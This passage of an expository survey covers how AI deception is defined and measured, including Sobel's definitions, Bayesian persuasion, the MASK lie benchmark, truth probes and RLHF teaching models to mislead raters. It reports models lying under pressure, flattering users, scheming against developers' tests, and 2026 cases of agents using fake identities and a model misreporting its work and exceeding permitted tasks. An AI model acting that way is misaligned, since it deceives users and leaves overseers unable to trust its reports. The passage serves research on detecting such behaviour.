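| Damage | Another available message would have led the receiver to a better decision | The user accepts a broken program |
| Bluff | The sender deceives, and would have acted differently towards a receiver who knew the truth | The assistant would have said "failed" to a user who had seen the log |

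To define "closer to the truth", Sobel compares the message *m* that the sender chose with another available message, *n*. The chosen message is deceptive if

beliefs after *m* = *p* × (beliefs after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (beliefs that rule out the truth),

where *p* is less than 1. In other words, the receiver believes a diluted version of what he could have believed.

In the 1,000 test runs from the first section, a user who hears "passed" puts the probability of failure at only 60/725, or about 0.08. The user would expect "failed" to be reported correctly after the other 240 failures and wrongly after 35 passes, so hearing it would raise the probability to 240/275, or about 0.87. The beliefs after "passed" are roughly a mixture of one part the beliefs after "failed" and nine parts certainty that the tests passed, so saying "passed" after a failure is deceptive.

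Under Sobel's definitions, if every seller exaggerates and every buyer discounts the exaggeration correctly, the sellers' claims are lies but deceive nobody. A sender who reveals only part of the truth when he could have revealed all of it deceives without lying, even if the receiver ends up knowing more than before. This is because Sobel compares the receiver's beliefs with those another message would have produced, whereas Fallis and Lewis compare them with the receiver's earlier beliefs.

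Under Sobel's definition, the predatory firefly's imitation is deceptive if she had another flash available that would have given her away, even though the imitation improved the male's overall accuracy. The assistant that says "passed" every time leaves the user's probability unchanged at 0.70, so an accuracy test detects no problem. Under Sobel's definition, saying "passed" after a failure is still deceptive if the user would have believed "failed", but not if the user ignores everything the assistant says.

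A drawback of Sobel's definition is that anyone who could have been more informative may count as a deceiver. Sobel acknowledges that the definition may be too broad and offers a stricter version, in which the alternative message must move the receiver's beliefs in a straight line towards the truth. The two versions are equivalent when there are only two states. He informally describes deception as deliberate, but his formal definition does not require intent.

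### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example that challenges all these definitions. A prosecutor wants convictions. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, but not which ones. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order. The judge sees the design of the investigation, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result honestly.

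The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation between these two, which always indicates guilt when the defendant is guilty but also does so for three in seven innocent defendants.

| Out of 100 defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
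| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants whose result points to guilt are guilty, so the judge puts each one's probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts all 60. The prosecutor can't get more convictions, because the judge's posteriors must average 0.3, her prior. If she gives a share *x* of defendants a probability of at least 0.5, the average is at least 0.5*x*, so *x* can't exceed 0.6.

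The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. If she acquitted everyone without it, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, again 70 in total. She sends the other 30 innocent defendants to prison even though she has followed the evidence correctly.

For each of those 30, the result raised the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, so it moved the judge away from the truth. The judge decided wrongly, and the prosecutor won a conviction he would have lost if she had known the facts. These cases meet Skyrms's definition. They also seem to meet the revised one, since there are only two states and the prosecutor chose the investigation because it would produce such results. Sobel's definition doesn't fit easily, because his sender knows the truth when choosing a message, and this prosecutor doesn't.

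It seems wrong to call the judge deceived. She knows how the investigation works, and when she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, half of those defendants are guilty. If a mistake in a single case were enough to count as deception, every imperfect medical test would deceive some patients whenever the clinic profits from treating them. The prosecutor has kept the judge from learning more, which is closer to the negative deception of Chisholm and Feehan.

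If he had concealed the design, the judge could have been misled. Suppose she thought that the investigation would point to guilt for only 10 of the 70 innocent defendants. She would then put the probability of guilt at 30/40, or 0.75, when it was really 0.5. Her beliefs would be wrong across all such cases, even though every report was honest. Commercial persuasion may often resemble this version more closely. A customer who asks an AI sales assistant for a recommendation is unlikely to know how its designers decided what it would compare.

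### A functional definition for AI

The survey *AI Deception* builds on this work on animal signals. It sets out to identify deception by its effects, without assuming that an AI system has intentions. A receiver takes in a signal, forms a belief and acts. The signal is deceptive if

1. the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit, which may be indirect or long-term,
2. the action is rational given the receiver's belief, under some model of decision-making, and
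3. the receiver's belief differs from the sender's, though it need not be false.

In the survey's terms, deception is *sustained* when a series of signals keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth over time, in a way that increases or could increase the sender's benefit.

The last of the three conditions has the strange consequence that someone with a true belief can count as deceived. Suppose the tests passed, but the assistant misreads the log, believes they failed, and says "passed" to get its work accepted. The user's belief is true, but it differs from the assistant's, so the user counts as deceived. Sartre's prisoner would count as having deceived the guards for the same reason. The survey's account of sustained deception instead compares the receiver's beliefs with the facts, so the two parts of the definition can conflict.

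Comparing beliefs also brings back part of the problem the definition was meant to avoid, because an observer must still know what the sender believes, though not what it intends. An assistant that never opened the log may have no belief to compare with the user's, so it is unclear whether it meets the condition. The prosecutor clearly doesn't meet it, because he and the judge start with the same probability and see the same result. Yet the survey gives Bayesian persuasion as an example of how a sender can use deception systematically.

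"Benefit" is just as difficult to define. An animal benefits by surviving and reproducing, and the defender in the war game has a table of payoffs. A chatbot might be said to benefit from good ratings or continued use, both of which the survey mentions, or from its developer's income or progress on a task in its instructions. But a rating doesn't change the chatbot unless later training uses it, and almost any answer that people like could indirectly benefit somebody. Fallis and Lewis's reason for requiring a benefit suggests a narrower reading, in which the benefit is whatever makes the behaviour more likely to recur. For a trained model, that is usually the reward in training.

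The rationality condition excludes very little, since nearly any action is rational under some model of decision-making. None of the three conditions states that the signal caused the belief, although the survey's explanation of them does.

To separate strategic falsehoods from hallucinations, *AI Deception* adds three marks that researchers can observe:

- adaptivity: the signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender increases,
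- persistence: it recurs in similar situations and grows stronger over time, and
- causal impact: controlled experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do, and so what the sender gains.

A false output that has all three marks counts as deception. An accurate warning that users appreciate could also have all three, so the marks are useful only for sorting outputs that researchers already know to be false. Adaptivity helps most in telling deception from error, since a model that gets the same fact wrong every time is also persistent and may well influence its users.

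### The citation, the advert and the flattery

In the survey's discussion, a model that makes up a citation because it has no access to real references has made an error, and any benefit from impressing the user is incidental. Making up citations becomes deception only when the model consistently exploits such falsehoods. Researchers could test for this by asking for sources in two settings, one where the user says a librarian will check every reference and one where nobody will. A model that invents citations equally often in both is probably hallucinating. If it invents far more when nobody will check, its behaviour is adaptive, unless the mention of a librarian made it more careful.

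Sobel's definition gives a quicker answer. The citation counts as deceptive because the model could have said "I don't know of any," which would have left the student better informed. But Sobel assumes that the sender knows the true state, so this answer holds only if the model has some information that the article doesn't exist. Someone who calls the citation a hallucination would probably deny that it does.

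Whether the selective advert misinforms customers depends on what they expect. Suppose a customer thinks that 80 out of 100 phones have reliable screens, and that a sales assistant would mention an unreliable one three times out of four. The assistant praises the camera and says nothing about the screen. The customer would expect this silence for all 80 good phones and five of the 20 bad ones, so their probability of a reliable screen rises from 0.80 to 80/85, or about 0.94. If the screen is unreliable, the silence has misinformed the customer by Skyrms's test. A more cynical customer, who expects assistants never to mention defects, stays at 0.80 and so has not moved away from the truth.

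Sobel would count both customers as deceived if they would have believed the assistant had it mentioned the defect. The survey's definition would too, if the assistant believes that the screen is unreliable and benefits from the sale. That seems the better result for the cynical customer, who still buys a bad phone that they would have avoided if the assistant had added one sentence about the defect. But counting such omissions as deception requires some limit on what a seller has to disclose, and none of these definitions provides one.

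*AI Deception* classifies sycophancy as a social form of deception. The flattering answer fits the three marks well if the chatbot approves of the loan calculation more often when the user seems to hope it is right, does so reliably, and affects what the user decides. But the survey also requires the user's belief to differ from the chatbot's. A chatbot that can't do the arithmetic may have no view about the calculation, so not all sycophancy can count as deception under the survey's own conditions.

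On Artiga and Paternotte's account, whether a flattering answer is deceptive depends on why the raters rewarded agreement. If they missed mistakes and gave high marks because they believed the answers, then misinforming people helps to explain the model's habit of agreeing, and the flattering answer is deceptive. If they simply enjoyed agreement, correct or not, the user's false belief is a by-product, like the thumping of the heart. Developers could investigate this by comparing marks from raters who had the correct solution with marks from raters who didn't, a more direct test than biologists can usually make of a trait's history.

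### Testability and overcounting

With a functional definition of deception, researchers can change a system's incentives, count its false statements and find out what users believe afterwards. A definition based on intention first requires them to find evidence of an aim. However, a functional definition may also cover behaviour that most people would call error.

Suppose a coding assistant always tries to report test results correctly but misreads one failure in five as a pass. Each misreading makes the user's beliefs less accurate, gets faulty work accepted and wastes the user's time. If accepted work counts as a benefit to the assistant, it is a deceiver under Skyrms's definition. It isn't one under the survey's definition, because it believes its own reports, but an outside observer can't see that directly. Adaptivity, here whether the error rate changes when more depends on acceptance,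 offers some evidence. If the rate stays at one in five, the mistakes are probably honest. If it rises to two in five, they look strategic, unless the important tasks also had longer and more confusing logs.

Requiring proof of intention would clear the honest assistant, but it would also miss some harmful cases. Training can give a chatbot a persistent habit of flattery that leads people into bad loans, and no one may be able to show what the chatbot was aiming at.

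Sobel's separation of the questions avoids some of these difficulties. An auditor could report how often an assistant's statements were false, how far they moved users' beliefs from the truth, what the users lost, and whether the rate of false statements rose with the reward. Developers could act on each figure even if philosophers still disagreed about which combination counts as deception.

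## Do language models have the beliefs and intentions that the definitions require?

Some functional definitions of deception, like the intentional ones, depend on what the sender believes. A logician can write Bₛ¬p to state that an assistant that has read a failed test log believes p is false. Nobody writes such a belief into a language model. The model is a huge set of numbers that training has adjusted until it predicts text well and gives answers that people like. Whether it can lie depends partly on what it means for such a system to believe something.

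### Three meanings of "the model believes p"

Saying that a model believes p can mean that it consistently answers p, that it acts as if p were true, or that it has an internal state that tracks whether p is true. The table shows how each meaning applies to a coding assistant that says "passed" after a test has failed.

| Meaning of "it believes the test failed" | Evidence | What follows about the report "passed" |
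|---|---|---|
| It answers consistently | Asked neutrally, in several wordings, it says that the test failed | The report contradicts what the assistant says when it has no reason to say anything else |
| It acts as if the test failed | It goes back to repair the code, and would have moved on after a pass | The report contradicts a belief that predicts the assistant's other behaviour |
| It has an internal state that tracks the result | A pattern in its computations differs between passes and failures, and it uses that pattern | The assistant represented the failure while it was reporting a pass |

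Consistent answers are the easiest evidence to collect, but they show only that the assistant can produce the right answer, not that it had the answer in mind when it wrote the report. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia may still say Sydney when rushed.

Sahbane and colleagues defined belief by action in the war game. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind take a similar view in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. A programmer relies on such a prediction when they correct a prompt because the model "thinks" the project uses a different tool.

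If people keep investing in the stock market, we infer that they expect it to rise, whatever they say. Inferring beliefs from actions works less well for chatbots because a language model's only behaviour is its text, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Coding agents offer better evidence because they also act. For example, an agent that says a test passed and then repairs the failing function has contradicted its own report.

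Evidence of an internal state would be the most useful, because an observer could detect a lie as the model told it. But a pattern inside the model can carry information without being a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding's work on representation: the pattern must carry information about whether a claim is true, the model must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about whether share prices will rise or fall. You can forecast well by reversing his tips, so they contain information about the market. But he buys shares according to his own forecasts, not your reversed ones, so the reversed forecasts are not what he believes.

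### Could a text predictor believe anything?

Some researchers think language models can't have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a model only predicts which words are likely to follow which, so its mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and keeping track of what is true might similarly help a model predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do. Some evidence supports them. For example, a model trained on the board game Othello keeps an internal representation of the board.

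The reply shows only that a model could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this and treat whether any particular model does as a largely empirical question. Knowing physics helps a model predict the next line of a physics textbook, but predicting the next line of a horoscope requires knowing what astrologers write. A model trained on both might track what is true, what various people say, or some mixture.

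### Testing statements against beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, infer a model's beliefs from the consistency of its answers. MASK contains 1,500 examples. They kept 500 of these private to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. Each example concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement.
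2. The researchers ask about the same claim three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares them. If the statement made under pressure differs from the belief, it counts as a lie.

A model's honesty therefore does not depend on whether its beliefs are true. Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models, the newest from February 2025. The table gives the results for four. The fifth column, calculated from the two columns before "Neither", shows how often each model lied when it gave a clear answer.

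| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies as a share of clear answers | Lied at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% | 35.8% |

Every model was plainly honest in fewer than half of the examples. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly) but to score worse on honesty (−0.60).

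The honesty score needs careful interpretation, however, because it is only the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores 87 against 73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it told the truth less than a third as often. A small model's apparent honesty may largely be ignorance or evasion. When Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief, the negative correlation between capability and honesty weakened, and on the ten-try measure it disappeared. Their results give more support to the claim that greater capability doesn't make models honest than to the claim that it makes them dishonest.

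The automated scoring matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked examples. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier statements, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

MASK uses the traditional definition of lying, but tests only the model's belief, not its intention to mislead. Its designers built that intention into the scenarios and did not check for it separately. Some prompts ask the model to write disinformation, so any deception is aimed at later readers, not at the user who asked for it. A statement that contradicts a model's usual answer is worth counting, but calling it a lie assumes an intention that MASK does not measure.

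### Is a model playing a part lying?

One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. When Smith and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reassured the President, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, like a character in a thriller. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Gemini may have been playing a role, much as an actor can say something false on stage without lying.

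Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in real use. All except Gemma, an open model, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real software. When asked who would write the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. These answers don't prove that the models doubted the prompts while responding to them, since the question itself might have raised the doubts.

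A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Under questioning, Gemini usually kept saying it was Qwen, and it stopped only when they presented convincing evidence or used much more forceful prompts. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They concluded that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. A test that compared Gemini's answer with answers from other conversations would misclassify this sincere mistake as a lie.

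Ren and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by excluding obviously fictional scenarios and prompts that claimed to present new evidence. GPT-4o's admissions also suggest that it could distinguish what it had said from what was true, though an actor can do that too. A more practical reply is that a model that easily slips into a role may mislead a real user who doesn't know it is acting. The distinction hardly matters to that user, but it matters much more to someone training a lie detector on these examples, because the detector may learn to recognise fiction.

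### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small program that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest kind calculates

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b),

where the h's are activations, the w's and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If an assistant says "the tests passed" while the probe gives that sentence a score near 0, the probe has supposedly caught a lie. Other probes learn directly from examples labelled honest or deceptive. Either way, the appeal is that nobody has to take the model's word for anything.

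Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt probes designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and tested them on Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained the probes on simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes were right between 69% and 97% of the time on subjects left out of training. But accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing, on negated scientific facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the un-negated facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in the original examples.

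They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. If the probe gives them scores *x* and *y*, training tries to minimise

(1 − *x* − *y*)² + min(*x*, *y*)².

The first part penalises scores that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving everything 0.5. But a probe can reduce the penalty to zero by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. The probe came close to this at the model's last layer, where the average score was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for those with one, even though the researchers had adjusted the activations to disguise the difference. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, hardly better than guessing.

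Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would probably produce better probes. Their deeper objection is that researchers can label only statements whose truth they already know. Most of those statements are also widely believed or easy to look up, so a probe that had learned "true and commonly believed" might pass every test. It would then fail on questions where the model has information that people lack, which is where a lie detector would be most valuable.

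Smith and colleagues add that a model might produce different kinds of lies by unrelated mechanisms, with no internal sign common to all of them. Questioning human suspects works, to the extent that it does, partly because lying tends to be stressful, and a model may or may not have an equivalent sign. To find out, researchers need examples they can confidently label as lies, but role-play and changed beliefs make those hard to obtain. These problems persist, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines role-play failures and spurious correlations.

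One response is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B so that its activations moved towards those it produced when told to be honest, and its honesty score rose by about 13 points. The result bears on Harding's requirement that the model use the pattern, since changing the pattern changed the behaviour. It doesn't show that the pattern was a belief, because the same change could have made the model more cautious in general.

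Researchers can also try to plant a belief by training a model on invented documents that treat a chosen falsehood as fact. According to Smith and colleagues, this sometimes fails, especially if the falsehood is implausible, so researchers still have to check what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest using statements with known probabilities instead. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, a good probe should give "the ball drawn is purple" a score of 0.4. This would test whether probes can measure a model's uncertainty, which true-or-false labels can't do.

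Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. Follow-up questions might help in cases like the selective advert. If a customer asks whether the screen has any known faults, the sales assistant must disclose the fault, avoid the question or say something false, and a lie detector could catch the falsehood. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) instead pursues detectors for particular kinds of deception.

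### Habit or plan?

An intentional definition of deception requires the sender to intend to create a false belief, not only to make a false statement that contradicts its own belief. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to form a false belief, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like a dog whining out of habit than a poker player bluffing.

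We can at least guess an animal's goals, such as food, safety and mates, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and several combinations may explain the same action.

Smith and colleagues describe a user who says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help him make a weapon, and who demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a deliberate lie, but it frequently went on to say that the answer was meant to disrupt his plans. Telling him this would defeat the purpose of lying. The model may have been combining a refusal with the instruction to give one letter, or it may have been trying to deceive him and been unable to leave out the explanation.

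In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study of scheming, in which a system uses deception to undermine its developers' tests and controls. Smith and colleagues cite it as evidence that modern training methods do not reduce the rate of scheming to zero. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues object that researchers doing this kind of work read too much into anecdotes and into behaviour that their own prompts encouraged. The title alludes to earlier attempts to teach language to apes, in which some researchers too readily found meaning in the animals' signs.

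The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal is fair when it consists of a few striking conversations. It is weaker against a rate measured over many runs, but that rate may still reflect how often a model does what the prompt invites. In a widely used test, for example, the model plays a trading program called Alpha, which receives an illegal tip and later has to tell its manager whether it used inside information. If Alpha lies, the model may be deceiving someone or following the story. Researchers could vary what Alpha would gain by lying, following the causal tests of intention, but they would also need evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

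Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that lying reflects more than the wording of a single prompt. They asked models to choose between outcomes, including honest acts such as returning a lost wallet and dishonest ones such as falsifying a financial report. Models that more strongly preferred the honest acts tended to lie less on MASK. The correlation was moderate, and it was measured across models, so it can't establish what any model intended in a particular conversation.

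Smith and colleagues think that developers can address the flattering answer without deciding whether the chatbot intended it. Developers can measure how often a chatbot agrees with mistakes and change its training. A system that strategically hid its behaviour might undermine this approach, so Smith and colleagues consider detecting strategic deception a separate problem.

### What written reasoning can show

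Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a *chain of thought*. If a coding assistant writes that it will report a pass so that the user accepts its work, and then reports one, that is strong evidence of intent. Smith and colleagues consider such evidence sound for current models, which have trouble carrying out complicated plans without writing them down, but *AI Deception* treats it as uncertain whether written reasoning amounts to genuine intention. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, and a written plan may be part of a role the model is playing.

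We learn less from the absence of a plan to deceive in a model's reasoning than from its presence. Suppose that 40 of 100 false test reports are deliberate and 60 are mistakes, and that a plan appears in the reasoning behind 30 of the deliberate reports and, misleadingly, behind two of the mistakes. If we see a plan, the probability that the report was deliberate is 30/32, or about 94%. If we see none, it is 10/68, or about 15%. If a later model writes down its plan in only 10 of the 40 deliberate cases, the probability that a report with no visible plan was deliberate rises to 30/88, or about 34%.

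This also limits the use of written reasoning to train detectors. If researchers label a report deceptive only when the model's reasoning contains an admission, the detector may learn to recognise admissions. The researchers would then have no labelled examples for testing whether it can detect deception without one. Some developers also withhold their models' reasoning, so outside researchers can't always examine it.

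### Two cases from 2026

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that AI agents had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a program. A fake identity is better evidence of intent than a single false sentence because it is useful only if someone believes it. An agent that keeps several identities apart also acts as if it knows they are not separate people.

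Even so, the agents could have been copying a pattern from their training text, where people often pose as others online. To apply the causal definition, investigators would need to know whether the agents' instructions had given them these roles, and whether the agents would have dropped the identities once the maintainer agreed to what they wanted. Whatever the answers, the maintainer was misled if he believed he was hearing from several real people.

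In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, over behaviour closer to the false test report. Internal tests found more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

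A record of an agent's actions can show that its account of them is false, and perhaps that it had the correct information, but the published descriptions do not establish the motive. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as less reliable when explaining its work, a description that could cover lies, bullshit and honest mistakes. It also reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. As with the false test report, training that rewards finished work may have made false claims habitual, but none of the reports establishes this.

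OpenAI didn't need to settle whether the model intended to deceive before withholding it, since users would have received inaccurate accounts either way, but the right remedy may depend on the answer. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the root cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6 and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. Rewarding accurate accounts should reduce false ones if they are a habit, but if the model misreports its work because of what it expects people to believe, the same training might make it accurate only when it expects a check. OpenAI could test for this in the same way as for invented citations, by varying whether the model expects a check.

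## How can we measure whether an AI system misleads its users?

MASK and the probes compare what a model says with what it appears to believe. Neither shows what the reader came to believe, and a reader may disbelieve a lie or draw a false conclusion from true statements. To find out whether a system misled someone, researchers need to know the facts and what that person believed before and after the conversation.

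### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turn this comparison into a score called *belief misalignment*. They write the facts as a list of claims, each 1 if true and 0 if false, and the listener's belief in each claim as a number from 0 to 1. The listener's error is the distance between belief and fact, added up over all the claims. The score is

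belief misalignment = (error after the conversation − error before it) / number of messages from the speaker.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a loan calculation that contains a mistake. The user initially gives a probability of 0.5 that the calculation is right, so the error is 0.5. The chatbot says the calculation looks right, and the user's probability rises to 0.8. The error is now also 0.8, so the message produced a misalignment of +0.3. If the calculation had been right, the same change would have reduced the error from 0.5 to 0.2, for a score of −0.3. Like the functional definitions, the score does not depend on the sender's intention, but unlike them, it also does not depend on whether the sender benefits.

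Abdulhai and colleagues tested the score on conversations between two language models, a speaker and a listener with no reason to suspect deception. There were four tasks: a seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls. A language model also estimated the listener's beliefs as the conversation went on.

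Twenty people then rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.61 with a count of false statements. A measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved, in either direction, correlated at 0.74. With so few dialogues, the gap between 0.79 and 0.74 may mean little, but both measures based on the listener matched the ratings more closely than all three based on the speaker's statements.

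### Reading the headline rates

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26% of dialogue turns without being told to, and that telling them to deceive raised deceptiveness by up to 31%. The 26% matches the average share of messages that a judging model labeled deceptive, so it doesn't measure how many listeners were misled. They also report a 43% rate for models trained on human feedback, but this looks like an average misalignment score, in which case it can't be compared with the 26%.

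The misalignment scores are hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. In the house task, the original scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling simply stretched that range, a conversation that left the buyer exactly as well informed as before would score about 0.67. The average for the task was 0.42, which would mean that buyers ended up closer to the truth on average. This could happen even if the seller told some lies, since sellers also say many true things.

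The same problem affects the study's most hopeful result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a reward for keeping misalignment low. It scored 0.11 for misalignment in the house task, against 0.49 for the developer's own instruction-trained version, and they describe this as a 77.6% reduction in deception. But a percentage reduction makes sense only if zero means no deception, and on this scale it probably doesn't, just as 0°C doesn't mean no heat. The improvement still looks large, although the model's task reward also fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Another version, trained to imitate a filtered set of dialogues, had a misalignment of 0.25 and a task reward of 0.52, so a company that wants its assistant to sell things might well prefer it.

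Some other results are odd. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's score rose from 0.68 to 0.75 when the researchers told it to be honest about the house, and fell to 0.47 when they told it to lie. They suggest that safety training makes the model resist orders to lie, and that a model told to be truthful may add so many caveats that it confuses the listener. Alternatively, the score may partly measure something other than honesty, such as how well the simulated buyer follows the conversation.

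### An index of indifference to truth

Belief misalignment doesn't distinguish a careless speaker from a calculating one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, look at the speaker again, using a *Bullshit Index* based on Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth. For each of many statements, they record the probability *p* that the model gives it in a multiple-choice question. They also record *y*, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The index is

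Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|,

where |*r*| is the size of the correlation between *p* and *y*, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.

For example, suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to two claims about a phone and 0.1 to two others. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the opposite, the correlation is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's statements depend on its beliefs as much as an honest speaker's do. If it asserts one claim from each pair and denies the other, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. The index is also low for a model that sincerely states false beliefs, so the index can distinguish an honest hallucination from bullshit.

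Values in between are more ambiguous. If the assistant asserts three of the claims and denies only one that it thinks false, the index is about 0.42, whether it lied about the third claim to sell phones or didn't care if that claim was true. If it asserts all four claims, the index is undefined, because a correlation requires some variation.

Liang and colleagues also sort bullshit into four main categories.

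| Category | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Uses attractive language that adds nothing | "This is a phone for people who live boldly" |
| Weasel words | Stays too vague for anyone to check | "Many users may notice better battery life" |
| Paltering | Says something true in order to mislead | "Reviewers loved the camera", when the screen tends to fail |
| Unverified claims | Asserts something without evidence | "It charges faster than any rival" |

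They treat sycophancy as a further subtype. Paltering means telling a misleading truth. These categories are broader than the logicians' definition of bullshit, which excludes anything the speaker believes to be true.

People find the categories hard to apply. In two studies with 1,500 participants in total, agreement between raters was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model that did most of the labelling matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases. It may apply the labels more consistently than people do, but its labels could still be wrong.

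### Training on human approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers reward the answers that raters prefer. If the raters can't always recognise a wrong answer, developers may reward answers that only look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave readers three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and gave student programmers ten minutes to judge a program. Training the model on human approval made people accept more of its output, but the output was hardly more likely to be correct. Readers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after. With a more general reward, based on the preferences of chatbot users, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Students accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before the training and 47.9% after.

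The trained model was better at inventing convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and they tended to pass the few simple tests that students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. They also tried a probe that almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own model, the probe did little better than chance, so testing people revealed a problem that probing the model's internals missed.

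Liang and colleagues followed this in 2025 with a simulated shop, where a customer asks for a product with a certain feature. The assistant has information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it doesn't, or no information either way. The table shows how often an assistant based on Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

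| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
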